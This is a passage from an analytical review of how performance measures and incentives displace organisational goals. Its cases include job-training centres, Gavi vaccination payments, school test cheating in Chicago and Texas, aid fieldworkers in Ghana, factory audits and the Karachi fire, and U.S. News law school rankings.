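In 1988, nine of the 16 states that Courty and Marschke examined tried to reverse the incentive by paying centres for enrolling groups such as school dropouts, older workers or young people from minorities. Courty, Kim and Marschke (2008) found that incentives of this kind worked, and that the extra people centres admitted were less employable members of the favoured group.

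### The department's revisions

In 1990 the Department of Labor began to phase out the measures taken on the exit date. Investigators had found that these seemed to push centres towards quick job placement, which did not improve people's skills in a lasting way. At about the same time, the department dropped a measure of cost per job because, it said, this had the "unintended effect of constraining the provision of longer-term training programs". It replaced them with measures of employment and earnings three months after exit.

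Courty and Marschke surveyed managers at the 16 centres about the change in 1994. Nine of the eleven who answered this part said that caseworkers now monitored people until the three months were up. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothing during that time, and caseworkers pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. All the managers said they stopped contacting clients after the third month. Some of this help may have kept people in jobs they then held for years. But Courty and Marschke remark that the new measures may simply have shifted the centres' attention three months later. In Heckman and colleagues' comparisons, the later measures usually predicted gains less well than the earlier ones. The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 replaced JTPA but kept the basic structure of its incentives, according to Courty, Heinrich and colleagues (2011).

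The move from long training to quick placement is the best candidate for goal displacement in this programme, because it changed staff's daily work. The evidence for it comes from investigators and officials, and nobody has measured what was lost as a result. Congress set the goal and ordered the measures in the same act, so the goal came before the demand for measures only in that earlier training programmes had shared it.

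The comparison between groups could easily have missed such a loss, as Heckman and colleagues show with an invented example. Group A gains 100 from classroom training and 40 from job-search help, while group B gains 30 and 40. A centre trying to maximise gains gives A classroom training and B job-search help, for a total gain of 140. But on the official measure, job-search help scores 40 for either group, while classroom training scores only 20 for A and 10 for B. A centre trying to win the award therefore gives both groups job-search help, and the total gain falls to 80. A researcher who then compares the groups finds equal scores and equal gains, which do not reveal the loss of 60.

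### Payments for vaccinated children

In 2000, Gavi, the international alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, began offering governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having had all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. Governments calculated this number from clinics' records. Researchers had a separate count from household surveys, in which interviewers visit a sample of homes and ask about each child's vaccinations. The survey results did not affect the payment.

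*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim et al., 2008) compared the vaccination coverage governments reported with survey estimates in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. Coverage improved throughout, but only half as fast as governments had reported, according to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008). By 2006, the 51 countries that had received Gavi's payments claimed to have vaccinated 13.9 million additional children, but the estimate based on surveys was about 7.4 million. Gavi had paid out $290 million, and the survey figures would have justified about $150 million.

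Some of the gap could be honest error. Clinics in poor countries keep patchy records, and a health ministry that underestimates how many children live in a district will overestimate the share it has vaccinated. Surveys can be wrong too. *Survey measurement of vaccine acceptance and uptake in LMICs* (Collins et al., 2024) found across 14 countries that people typically claimed far more vaccinations than official records showed. In Gavi's countries the surveys gave lower figures than the official reports, so if parents there exaggerated too, the true gap was wider than Lim and colleagues thought.

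Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, attribute part of the gap to the payments. They studied African countries and concluded that governments had misreported vaccination to the donor that rewarded it. They also think schools misled governments about primary enrolment. When countries abolished school fees and began to fund schools by the number of pupils, the gap between official and surveyed enrolment grew by about 10 percentage points, from 2.4, according to the Center for Global Development. Two unrelated services overreported when money came to depend on the count, which makes honest error a less convincing explanation.

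None of this shows that Gavi's payments displaced anyone's goal. According to the surveys, millions more children got their vaccinations, though many might have got them without the payments. The false reporting cost Gavi money and could harm children if a ministry believed its own figures and stopped looking for those it had missed. To find displacement, researchers would need to know whether health workers neglected other care to give the doses that earned money, which surveys of coverage with this one vaccine don't measure.

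In its reply to the study, Gavi pointed out that Lim and colleagues had found no misuse of the money. It said it was reviewing the countries where the two sources differed most, and defended payment by results, saying it had brought vaccination to more children. Lim and colleagues wanted monitoring that was independent of the governments being paid and open to challenge. Reporting does not seem to have become more accurate since. In a later analysis, the Center for Global Development found that countries' errors used to cancel out on average but have increasingly tended to overstate vaccination, especially in the poorest countries. The analysis covers vaccination reporting in general, so these errors can't all be due to Gavi's incentive.

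### Test scores in Chicago and Texas

In 1996 Chicago's school district began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored too low. Scores in reading and maths rose sharply. Teachers and principals had a motive to inflate the scores, and they had custody of the answer sheets.

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for Chicago classrooms where test scores jumped one year and fell back the next, since children don't usually forget a year's learning by the following spring. They combined this with odd patterns in the answers, such as the same run of answers from many pupils in one room. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of the city's elementary classrooms each year, and that small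 changes in incentives made cheating noticeably more common.

In spring 2002 the district retested more than 100 classrooms under close supervision, some picked out by Jacob and Levitt's method and others chosen at random. *Catching Cheating Teachers* reports that scores fell sharply in the suspect classrooms. Classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers kept those gains, and so did the randomly chosen ones. Most of the improvement in Chicago therefore did not come from teachers changing students' answers.

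But a supervised retest can't show whether pupils learned the subject or only the test. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, used a separate state exam that had few consequences for schools. Younger pupils made gains on the district's test but did no better on the state exam than they would have without the policy. He also found that schools placed more children in special education, held some back before they reached a grade in which scores counted, and diverted effort from science and social studies. In the Andhra Pradesh trial, by contrast, bonuses for maths and language came with gains in science.

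Deming and Jennings (2012) point out in *Long-Run Impact of School Accountability On Educational Attainment and Earnings* that neither higher scores nor gaming settles whether pupils were better off. The best evidence comes from Texas, which in the 1990s rated its high schools largely by how many pupils passed a state exam. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues followed pupils into adulthood and used their degrees and earnings at 25 as the independent measure, since schools could not have tampered with either.

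When a school risked the lowest rating, Low Performing, its pupils did better on the exam, and years later they were more likely to have finished a four-year degree and were earning more. Pressure to reach a higher rating had no overall effect, and the lowest-scoring pupils in schools under that pressure suffered large losses in education and earnings. One possible reason, according to Deming's *When Does Accountability Work?* in Education Next, is that schools within reach of a better rating seem to have moved more of their weakest pupils into special education, where their scores didn't count. Schools in danger of the bottom rating had too many failing pupils to do this, so they had to teach them.

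These pupils are the clearest case of displacement in these programmes. Their schools already had a duty to educate them but shifted attention to the rating, and the pupils ended up worse off than similar pupils whose schools were not under that pressure. The schools began by choosing whose results to count, and this became displacement because the pupils left out also lost teaching or expectations that would have helped them. Yet the same rating system brought other schools closer to their purpose.

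Congress extended testing of this kind to the whole country with the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001. The act required schools to test at least 95 per cent of pupils, including those with disabilities, which made it harder to exclude the weakest.

### Work without a second measure

Comparisons of this kind can miss benefits as well as harm. If targets had made every caseworker in JTPA work harder, and so added $100 to every trainee's earnings, Heckman and colleagues' method would not have detected the gain, because it measured only differences between groups. They know of one study that measured such an effect in a job programme, which found that a British scheme of team bonuses raised productivity in small teams but not in large ones.

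If a funder starts to pay by an independent measure, such as a reliable survey, Goodhart's law applies to that measure too, and the funder may lose its means of checking the scheme. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke looked for gaming by checking whether a measure's correlation with the true goal fell once rewards were tied to it, and they found signs of this in data from a public organisation.

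Work that no measure covers is the hardest to assess. Researchers could check exam scores against earnings because tax and employment records already existed, and vaccination counts against surveys because donors had long funded surveys. Schools are also meant to teach children to be good citizens and to settle quarrels, but none of these studies measures either. If Chicago's teachers cut short a class discussion to practise multiple-choice reading questions, the data would show only the rise in their pupils' reading scores.

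## Case studies and interviews in charities and aid agencies

Charities and aid agencies do a lot of work that no independent measure covers, such as giving people confidence or getting neighbours to act together. Researchers studying how outside demands affect that work have mostly interviewed staff or reconstructed an organisation's history.

### Workshops for the blind

*The Factory as a Social Service Organization* (1967), by the American sociologist Robert Scott, describes how workshops for the blind drifted from their purpose. Their founders wanted to prepare blind people for ordinary jobs. By the time of Scott's study, managers were running the workshops as factories that had to deliver goods on time. The fastest and most reliable workers had the best chance of succeeding in an ordinary job, but the workshops kept them because the managers depended on them most.

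Government buying added to the pressure. Under the Wagner-O'Day Act of 1938, federal agencies had to buy certain goods, such as brooms and mops, from nonprofit workshops for the blind. The Second World War brought much larger orders.

These orders can't be the whole explanation. The Act did not require workshops to keep their ablest workers, and a workshop that sold its brooms to shops had the same reason to keep them. Some workshops had begun to offer permanent work long before 1938. The Perkins school for the blind in Boston, for example, opened one around 1840 because its graduates could not find jobs elsewhere. Government buying probably strengthened a motive that commercial production had already created. To find out how much it added, a researcher would need to compare how many people the workshops placed in ordinary jobs before and after 1938, or with and without federal contracts.

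The case meets the first two conditions of the working test, because the goal came first and managers later decided who stayed based on production. It is less clear that the case meets the third. Many employers refused to hire blind people, so some of the workers managers kept may have had no outside job to go to.

### Accountability to funders and to the people served

A federal agency could reject a late delivery of brooms, but a trainee who wanted an ordinary job had little power to make the workshop find him one. Scholars call an organisation's duty to the people it serves downward accountability, and its duty to funders and regulators upward accountability. *Program Performance and Multiple Constituency Theory* (Campbell and Lambright, 2016) takes these terms from Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit management, who adds lateral accountability, to colleagues within the organisation.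 Downward accountability is usually the weakest, because clients who don't pay for a service can't put pressure on the organisation by withholding payment.

The two duties need not conflict. A funder can ask for clients' opinions of a service, and staff may want performance figures for their own use. Campbell and Lambright surveyed 48 funders and 109 service providers in six counties of New York State, and found that the two groups' reasons for collecting such information partly overlapped.

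Christensen and Ebrahim (2006), in *How does accountability affect mission?*, studied a nonprofit that served immigrants and refugees. They concluded that donors' reporting requirements did not necessarily help it achieve its mission. Its managers coped partly by giving priority to lateral accountability, leaving staff some slack time and building evaluation into ordinary tasks. They suggest that funders might gain more by paying for better communication inside such organisations than by asking for more detailed reports. The finding that reporting did not necessarily help does not by itself show that it displaced the nonprofit's own goals.

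### Fieldworkers in northern Ghana

*Seeking ‘conversations for accountability’* draws on interviews with thirty fieldworkers from eleven development organisations in northern Ghana in 2007 and 2008. The organisations got their core funding from foreign governments' aid agencies and international charities. In return they sent reports, usually quarterly and annually, with figures such as the number of patients visited or women repaying small loans on time.

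The funders of one water and sanitation organisation required it to use particular technologies that they thought were cheap, such as hand pumps, and it counted wells and boreholes in its reports. The fieldworkers said that these technologies were often unsuitable for the local ground and that wells soon dried up. They thought fewer, more expensive piped systems would do more good for the same money. But they kept installing the pumps and did not report the failures, because doing so would have made their performance look worse.

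The same organisation had to build 658 household latrines in rural areas, where heavy rain stopped the work for months. Its staff believed the need was greater in towns and that they could have finished the job there. Fieldworkers at an agricultural organisation used radio broadcasts and village meetings to help people identify their needs, but steered them towards the needs the funder had already chosen to address. The consultation should have made the organisation accountable to villagers, but it helped the organisation satisfy its funder instead.

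The funders' report forms left room for explanation as well as figures, and documents from DFID, then Britain's aid ministry, said that it wanted to learn lessons from projects. Many fieldworkers nevertheless believed that funders cared only about the figures. Some complained that nobody ever asked them about a report or told them how funders had used it, so they often left out or played down information that might have explained a poor result. A funder that received such reports would have had little reason to change its plans. The fieldworkers may have been partly wrong about the funders, since they did not attend every discussion between the funders and their managers.

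The interviews also contain much evidence against displacement. Fieldworkers in a child literacy organisation praised the requirement to track enrolment, attendance and dropout. A fieldworker in a poverty-reduction organisation had to explain why results differed from the plan, so he went to see whether farmers were using their tools properly and corrected those who weren't. When the literacy organisation found that a funder's timetable left too little time to train its teachers, it began the training in November instead of January. The researchers found that fieldworkers complied skilfully and remained committed to the people they served. They had expected from earlier work that external control might stifle initiative.

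The water project is the strongest candidate for displacement, because staff knowingly continued work they thought served the goal badly. But the original mistake was the funder's choice of technology. Reporting made that mistake harder to correct, though it might have persisted even if nobody had counted the wells. The researchers also relied on the fieldworkers' judgement that piped systems would have been better. An engineer might have pointed out that a village can repair a hand pump more easily.

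Some funders had begun to evaluate projects jointly with fieldworkers. The fieldworkers sometimes doubted the funders' motives, but in these meetings they shared information they had previously kept to themselves.

### Counting organised neighbourhoods

*Bearing More Risk for Results* (Benjamin, 2008) compared two funders that introduced performance frameworks for the community groups they supported. The first funded neighbourhood groups that built affordable housing and helped residents organise. Benjamin interviewed six of the funder's staff and 11 of the groups' 17 directors. The funder had previously given every group roughly the same amount. Under the new framework, it scored each group on six areas, including its board and its links with residents, and gave more money to those with higher scores and more ambitious targets.

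An independent evaluation found that housing production rose more than fourfold within two years. The number of community-building initiatives, such as safety schemes and classes for homebuyers, grew by 64 per cent, and almost a third of board members were new. The groups had also received training and other help, so the scores and targets can't account for all of the gains, but the gains were large and in work the groups already wanted to do.

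Organising residents was harder to score. To count as a high performer on one item, a group had to organise at least 15 new neighbourhood blocks, and most of its earlier blocks had to have met their goals in areas such as crime prevention. One of the funder's staff worried that an organiser could get residents to sign a ready-made plan and then report the block as organised. She did not allow this but knew of some "shenanigans". One director said a target for the number of residents who completed leadership training had made staff more tenacious but too focused on producing the number.

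Benjamin concluded that organisers had started to treat relationships with residents as a way to meet their targets. That is close to displacement, but the groups were also putting more effort into reaching residents than before. Whether residents were better off depends on whether more contacts, though shallow, helped them more than fewer good ones, and nobody measured this.

The second funder supported grassroots groups that campaigned on issues such as wages and immigrants' rights, and it did not tie money to results. It hired a consultant and let ten groups rework a standard evaluation framework over almost a year of monthly meetings. Benjamin interviewed four of the funder's staff and someone from each of the ten groups.

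One participant in these meetings explained why she could not judge her work only by whether a campaign succeeded. The safest way to get a task done was to give it to an experienced leader. But her group also existed to produce new leaders, so it had to give important tasks to people who might fail. The participants therefore divided the framework's outcomes into changes in the outside world and growth in people's ability to organise.

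Benjamin argues that payment by results shifts the risk of failure from the funder to the group, which then prefers safe methods. This differs from the usual multitask problem, in which staff neglect a task that isn't counted. A group paid by results could spend as many hours on the same campaign as before and still lose part of its purpose by choosing safer people to run it. The second case illustrates how this could happen but can't confirm that it does, because the funder never introduced payment by results.

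### Complaints and a random sample

Benjamin chose funders and grantees that were "wrestling" with performance measurement, which helps show how problems arise but gives little indication of how common they are. In Ghana, the researchers wrote to 31 organisations and 11 agreed to take part. Directors with complaints about funders may have been more willing to reply, or organisations in serious trouble may have ignored the letter. In eight of the 11, the researchers interviewed fieldworkers in groups, where it might have been awkward to admit to neglecting clients.

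Interviewees may exaggerate the harm done by reports because they dislike writing them. Interviews can also miss real harm, because an employee who has come to mistake the measure for the goal will say that everything is going well. Even an honest interviewee can only guess how her organisation would have done under different requirements.

Horvath (2023), in *Organizational Supererogation and the Transformation of Nonprofit Accountability*, followed 200 randomly chosen nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area from 2002 to 2016, as they faced growing demands for audits, financial ratings and evaluations. Choosing them at random avoided at least the problem of selecting troubled cases. He drew on surveys, tax returns, interviews with accountants and two rounds of interviews with directors.

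Much like interviewees elsewhere, the directors complained that compulsory evaluations took too much time and fitted their work badly. But their organisations disclosed more than anyone had asked for. Some devised their own criteria, hired independent analysts to apply them and published the results whether good or bad. Many added accounts of their work to their annual tax filings, and accountants began to worry that their clients were exposing themselves to legal liability. The organisations neither bent their goals to the outside criteria, as colonisation would imply, nor did the minimum to satisfy inspectors, as one would expect from decoupling.

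Horvath calls this supererogation, a term from moral philosophy for doing more good than duty requires. He attributes it to the nonprofits' belief in accountability as an ideal, even when they disliked the forms it took. His findings suggest that complaints about reporting are weak evidence of displacement, since these directors complained but kept their goals. However, a fuller report doesn't show that clients received better help, and writing reports that nobody requires takes time. Nonprofits in a prosperous part of California may find it easier to protect their goals than a small organisation in Tamale that depends on one foreign donor.

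### The overhead ratio

Some funders judge a charity by its overhead ratio, the share of its spending that goes on administration and fundraising. The ratio is easy to calculate from accounts and can expose a charity that spends most of its money on itself. But it can be badly misleading when the differences between charities are more ordinary, because it doesn't measure what their programmes achieve.

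Suppose two charities each spend $100,000 on helping people find lasting work. The first spends $10,000 of this on overhead and helps 80 people. The second spends $25,000 on overhead, including a good supervisor and a system for keeping track of clients, and helps 100. A donor who chose the charity with the lower overhead would pick the first, even though it spends $1,250 for each person it helps and the second spends $1,000.

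*The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Ann Goggins Gregory and Don Howard, 2009) described how funders' expectations of unrealistically low overheads can sustain themselves. Charities feel they have to conform, so they spend too little on things like computers and staff training, or report some overhead as programme costs. Their accounts then show low overheads, which confirms the funders' expectations.

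A charity that relabels its accountant's salary to lower the ratio is gaming the measure, but it still has an accountant. If it dismisses her instead, it may make worse decisions for years, and if that also leaves it less able to help clients, the ratio has displaced the charity's goal. Either response could produce the same accounts, so readers can't tell from a low reported ratio how much damage the measure has done.

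Funders also create some of the overhead they dislike. In Philea's *The accountability paradox* (2025), Chris Proulx gives the example of a charity that may have to classify medical supplies differently for each of three funders. Senior finance staff then spend time recasting the same transactions when they could be working on forecasts. Proulx helps run Humentum, which developed a common reporting standard as a remedy, so he has an interest in making the problem look serious. But the incentive he describes is plausible, since each funder sees only the work its own form creates.

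### Donors with little interest in performance

In the early 2000s, researchers writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review interviewed 22 wealthy donors and found that only four were strongly interested in better performance data. Most of the donors gave more than $50,000 a year. Almost all had made their money in finance or investing, so the researchers had expected them to want such data and had planned to ask what form it should take. The argument that metrics displace goals usually assumes that funders pay attention to the metrics, and these interviews suggest that many donors may not.

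Many of the others thought that almost any charity would do some good, or relied on a friend on the charity's board. Some had no time to study figures. Others distrusted them. One of these was Carter Bales, a private equity manager, who feared that measurement would focus on what was easy to count, such as the overhead ratio. Some also did not want charities to spend money on measurement.

Such donors are unlikely to displace a charity's goals with metrics, but they also don't reward good results. Jumpstart, which sends students to tutor preschool children, tracked the children's progress carefully. Its co-founder complained that although it doubled in size and improved its results each year, no donor had offered more money because of this. Big Brothers of Massachusetts Bay, a mentoring charity, was an exception. It found that some investors gave more when it showed them figures. One of them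 had agreed to meet for 20 to 30 minutes and stayed for an hour and a half.

The sample was small and mostly middle-aged men in Boston and New York, but it suggests that pressure from metrics may come mainly from institutions. Several donors said they relied on foundations to vet charities, and foundations have the staff to demand reports and read them.

### Honig's comparison of aid agencies

Aid agencies are funders, but they also answer to parliaments or executive boards. Honig (2018), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, argues that an agency that fears losing its budget will control its field staff tightly, both to prevent scandals and to produce numbers it can show to politicians. This can stop staff from using knowledge they can't prove to headquarters. In one of his examples, an agency runs a training project with a country's youth ministry, and a field officer senses that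 the minister is about to lose his job. She could protect the project by bringing career civil servants onto its steering committee, but only if headquarters lets her act on a hunch.

Honig also sees benefits in tight control, which he says limits corruption and bad judgement and suits work best done by following a standard procedure. He therefore predicted that it would do more harm as a country became less predictable. To test this, he assembled ratings of 9,312 projects that nine agencies had carried out in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. The agencies or their evaluators had rated each project's success, and Honig put these ratings on a scale from 1 to 6. He measured unpredictability with an index of state fragility, which ranged from 0 to 25 across the projects, and gave each agency an autonomy score between 0 and 1.

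In his simplest model, each extra point of fragility changes a project's expected rating by:

−0.170 + 0.205 × autonomy

The expected rating falls by about 0.055 for each additional point on the fragility index for the least autonomous agency in the data, which has an autonomy score of 0.56, and by about 0.006 for the most autonomous, which has a score of 0.80. In 2014, Armenia scored 7 on the fragility index and Nigeria scored 17. Over that ten-point difference, the first agency's expected rating falls by 0.55 and the second's by only 0.06.

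The estimate was smaller when Honig compared projects within the same country and narrow sector. The corresponding falls were then about 0.27 and 0.01, and the effect of autonomy was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. The pattern persisted when he accounted for whether project staff, an agency's evaluation office or an outside contractor had rated the project. He also found no sign that more autonomous agencies chose their countries differently. An earlier version, the Center for Global Development's *Penny Wise, Pound Foolish*, drew on evaluations of over 14,000 projects and likewise found that autonomy mattered more in fragile states.

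Honig's data can't show where tight control becomes better than autonomy, because he compared each agency's projects only with its other projects. He did this because a project that one agency rates 4 might be rated 3 by another. He could therefore tell that less autonomous agencies' ratings fell more in fragile countries, but not whether those agencies did better than the others in stable ones. His suggestion that reporting and tight control may work better in predictable countries comes from his theory. Benjamin's first case is more direct evidence that control can help. The number of homes rose greatly after the funder made its demands, and homes were easy to count and part of the goal.

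The autonomy score is also an indirect measure of reporting. Honig built it from surveys of aid practices, such as whether an agency used the recipient government's own financial systems and whether it required recipients to spend aid on goods from the donor country. The score agreed fairly well with a small survey of aid experts, but an agency can score badly for reasons unrelated to how many figures it demands. The project data include none of the ten least autonomous agencies for which he could calculate a score, perhaps because such agencies are reluctant to publish evidence of failure.

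One of the missing agencies is USAID, then the main American aid agency, which ranked 30th of 33 for autonomy. DFID ranked second. Both have since been absorbed into their countries' foreign ministries. Honig compared the two agencies through interviews about two projects in South Africa in the mid-2000s. Both projects tried to help municipal governments manage money and deliver services.

USAID's project began with training sessions of up to a day, often held in conference rooms, and recorded how many people attended. The records were accurate, but one person who worked on the project said the team could tell the training was failing. Another said it had little effect because trainers had no authority over municipal staff, who sometimes told them they were too busy. The person who led the project towards its end said it had chosen indicators that were easy to count and had increasingly focused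 on numbers to reach its target. DFID's contractors instead placed advisers in municipalities for two or three years and let them set the goals they reported on. Beneficiaries and staff said these advisers often, but not always, changed how a municipality worked.

The USAID training is a good example of means-ends decoupling, since trainers delivered it faithfully to little effect. The case for displacement is also stronger than in most interview studies, because a similar project in the same country gives some idea of what USAID might have achieved under other conditions. The comparison isn't clean, since resident advisers might be a better method than short courses however results are measured. Honig would reply that USAID preferred the courses because it could measure and verify them. USAID eventually placed some advisers in municipalities, by some accounts because South African officials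 had noticed that the British project was doing better. These advisers still had to report countable things such as meetings held and guidelines drafted.

South Africa was a relatively predictable country, so Honig presents it as a hard test for his theory. The result also suggests that predictability is not enough to make tight control work. The task matters too, because a municipality's competence is hard to measure anywhere. In the International Growth Centre's *Choices, choices*, Honig recommends more autonomy where situations are unpredictable and a project's aims are hard to measure, provided that field staff are motivated. The Ghanaian fieldworkers seem to have met that condition. Where staff are not motivated, he recommends hiring better people. The charity's board in the earlier example could similarly protect uncounted work by choosing a director who cared about it.

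## Audits and rankings used by buyers

A funder pays an organisation to do something for other people, and can write its measure into the contract. A buyer wants something for itself, such as jeans or a law degree, and uses a certificate or a ranking to decide where to get it. An organisation that does badly on the measure loses customers, often without being told why, and may have nobody to bargain with. The invented charity can ask the department to change the placement fee, but a law school can't negotiate with thousands of applicants who use the same magazine's ranking.

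Certificates and rankings also create different incentives. Any number of factories can pass an audit, and a factory that has passed gains little by doing better. In a ranking, a school can rise only if another falls, so no score is high enough for it to safely stop competing.

### How a brand inspects a factory

Clothing and electronics brands mostly buy from factories they don't own. They usually make these suppliers accept a code of conduct on wages, hours and safety, and many hire an auditing firm to check that the suppliers follow it. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The brand nearly always chose which factories to audit and decided whether the brand or the factory would pay, but sometimes a factory sought and paid for an audit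 itself to get a certificate.

The auditors used a checklist of yes-or-no items on child labour, forced labour, working hours, minimum wages, discipline, the treatment of foreign workers and subcontractors, and health and safety. Health and safety had 28 items, including locked exits and missing emergency lights. The right to join a union is harder to check this way. Short and colleagues left it out of their analysis because auditors applied it only to certain factories or interpreted it differently from country to country.

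When the firm announced an audit, the factory had several weeks to prepare. Some preparation is what the brand wants, since a manager who clears a blocked aisle makes the factory safer if the aisle stays clear. But he can also tell child workers to stay at home that day, or write a second set of payroll records showing legal hours. An auditor can see a locked door, but to find illegal overtime he has to compare time cards with payslips and question workers who may fear for their jobs. The firm ran courses on detecting false payrolls, and managers in the industry told the researchers that experienced auditors learn to detect child labour even when no children are present.

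### Which auditors find violations

The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories, such as their industry, can't explain the results. The auditing firm assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it is unlikely to have deliberately sent the strictest ones to the worst factories.

| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
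|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, rather than the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female rather than all-male team | 6% more |
| Mixed rather than all-male team | 7% more |
| Best-trained auditor had taken nine courses rather than two | About one more |
| Unannounced rather than announced | 0.2 more, not statistically significant |

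Teams with longer-serving auditors also recorded more violations, though each extra year of service added fewer. The researchers suggest several reasons for the gender difference, including that most workers in these factories are women, who may talk more openly to a female auditor.

Each of these effects is modest, but they multiply in the researchers' model, so a factory-paid, all-male team with a returning member would record about 17 per cent fewer violations than a brand-paid, mixed-gender team with no returning members.

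A difference of 8 per cent depending on who pays for the audit seems small compared with the effect of the new audit rules in Gujarat. This may be because the factories Short and colleagues studied sometimes paid for audits but mostly did not choose the auditor, so auditors had less to gain by pleasing them. The researchers also had no independent readings like those in Gujarat. They could only compare one team's findings with another's, so they could not have detected it if every team had missed half the violations.

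### The fire at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. Some reports put the number at nearly 300. Social Accountability International's (SAI's) *Q & A* (2012) confirms that the Italian company RINA had certified the factory on 20 August, 22 days before the fire. The certificate was for SA8000, SAI's standard for decent working conditions.

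RINA never visited the factory, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*. It subcontracted the audits to RI&CA, which carried them out in June and July. The campaign, which lobbies for garment workers, says RI&CA lacked accreditation from the body that oversees SA8000 certifiers and approved an unusually high share of factories in Pakistan.

The certificate covered the plant that burned, and the standard covers health and safety, so the certificate's scope was not the problem. But *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) describes the underlying audit as a check of policies, procedures and documentation. A factory can have all of these in order and still keep its exits locked.

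According to Short and colleagues, locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of the workers, in clear violation of the standard. RINA said in a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that the factory had complied at the time of the audit and that conditions had changed in the two months or so before the fire. That is possible, since a guard can lock a door as soon as the inspector leaves. But Aleem Ahmed, who had worked there for five years, told Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on the days auditors came. If he was right, the inspector may have accurately recorded conditions that the factory had staged. The barred windows are harder to explain this way, although an inspector might have accepted them if he believed workers could use the exits.

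A false certificate can do more harm than none if the buyer stops looking for problems. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* (2020) includes the argument that the certificate removed any incentive for the owners or the factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, to make the factory safer. That overstates the effect, since both still had reason to fear a fire. But a brand that relies on a certificate is less likely to send its own engineer. It is not known whether KiK would have sent one without the certificate.

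### Did audits make factories safer?

One disaster can't show how often audits fail, and Short and colleagues found some signs of improvement. After adjusting for the narrower scope of follow-up audits and for returning auditors, they found that a factory's second audit recorded on average 0.9 fewer violations than its first, its third 2.2 fewer and its fourth 2.8 fewer. Factories may have been fixing the problems that auditors found. They may also have been getting better at hiding them, for example by putting up extinguishers only for the day of the audit, which would also reduce the number of recorded violations.

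Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016), in *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, found more improvement where factories also faced pressure from institutions in their own country, where brands took a cooperative approach to monitoring, and where auditors were highly trained. These results also rest on what auditors recorded, but they are plausible. A factory that expects help with a problem has less reason to hide it than one that expects to lose an order, and a well-trained auditor is harder to fool.

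An ordinary audit leaves the supplier to find the money for repairs. A factory owner may know that his building needs another staircase but be unable to afford one. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing 1,100 factory workers, many global retailers went much further than auditing by signing a legally binding agreement to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on fire safety and structural repairs at their Bangladeshi suppliers.

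### Law schools and U.S. News

The magazine U.S. News & World Report began scoring American law schools in 1990. Applicants are buying an expensive degree and can't easily judge the teaching in advance, so many rely on the ranking. The formula combined surveys of schools' reputations with figures such as students' entrance test scores, spending per student and graduates' employment.

According to the ABA Journal, Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed 137 law school administrators and faculty members for their account of reactivity, and found that many schools spent heavily to improve their rank in a kind of arms race. Schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores and sent glossy brochures to people at other schools who might fill in the reputation survey.

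The ranking also changed admissions, because it used each school's median score on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which is scored from 120 to 180. Suppose a class has five students, with scores of 150, 155, 160, 165 and 170. Replacing the student who scored 155 with one who scored 161 raises the median from 160 to 161. Replacing the student who scored 150 with one who scored 159 leaves the median at 160, although this raises the average by more. An admissions officer watching the median therefore has a strong reason to prefer an applicant just above it to one just below, even if the second has overcome more or would make a better lawyer. Some schools put applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, whose students' scores the ranking did not count at the time.

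The ranking also changed the work of careers offices. Staff described spending more time tracing graduates to complete the employment figures, which left less time for advising students and meeting employers. This is closer to displacement than to gaming, because it took advisers away from students who needed advice. Some schools also gamed the figures by giving their own unemployed graduates temporary work so that they would count as employed, though this may have helped those graduates.

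In a 2009 follow-up article, Sauder and Espeland asked why schools had not kept the ranking away from their main work, as the theory of decoupling suggests they would. Part of their answer was that staff had internalised the ranking, which made them anxious and drew them in further when they tried to manipulate it. Resource dependence theory suggests another reason. A school can send a funder a report that nobody on its staff reads, but applicants, employers and graduates all see the ranking, and any of them may ask the dean why the school has fallen.

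Some of these falls meant very little. *Do Rankings Matter?* (2006), by Sauder and Ryon Lancaster, concluded that rankings help create differences between law schools by magnifying small, statistically random ones. Because a chance fall can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, a dean who thought the ranking worthless could still have good reason to spend money on improving the school's position.

The interviews give better evidence of what schools changed than of whether those changes harmed students. Rankings can also help applicants, especially those who don't know any lawyers to ask for advice. A school that has to count its unemployed graduates may discover that it has been serving them badly.

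### The withdrawal from the ranking

In November 2022 Yale's law school, which had ranked first every year, announced that it would withdraw from the ranking. Its dean, Heather Gerken, said the ranking discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers, offering need-based aid and admitting working-class students, Inside Higher Ed reported. Harvard also withdrew. Its dean, John Manning, told students and staff that the criteria worked against the school's commitments to socioeconomic diversity and need-based aid, according to The Washington Times (2022).

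Harvard also objected to a measure of graduates' debt. A school can reduce that debt by giving poorer students more aid, or by admitting more students whose families can pay. Both methods improve the figure, but the second costs less and works against the purpose of the first.

U.S. News replied that law schools must be held accountable for the education they provide, Fortune (2022) reported. Some schools agreed that applicants needed the information. Chicago, then ranked third, kept supplying data to prevent the use of inaccurate figures, according to 2Civility's *Top Law Schools Opt Out of U.S. News & World Report Rankings*.

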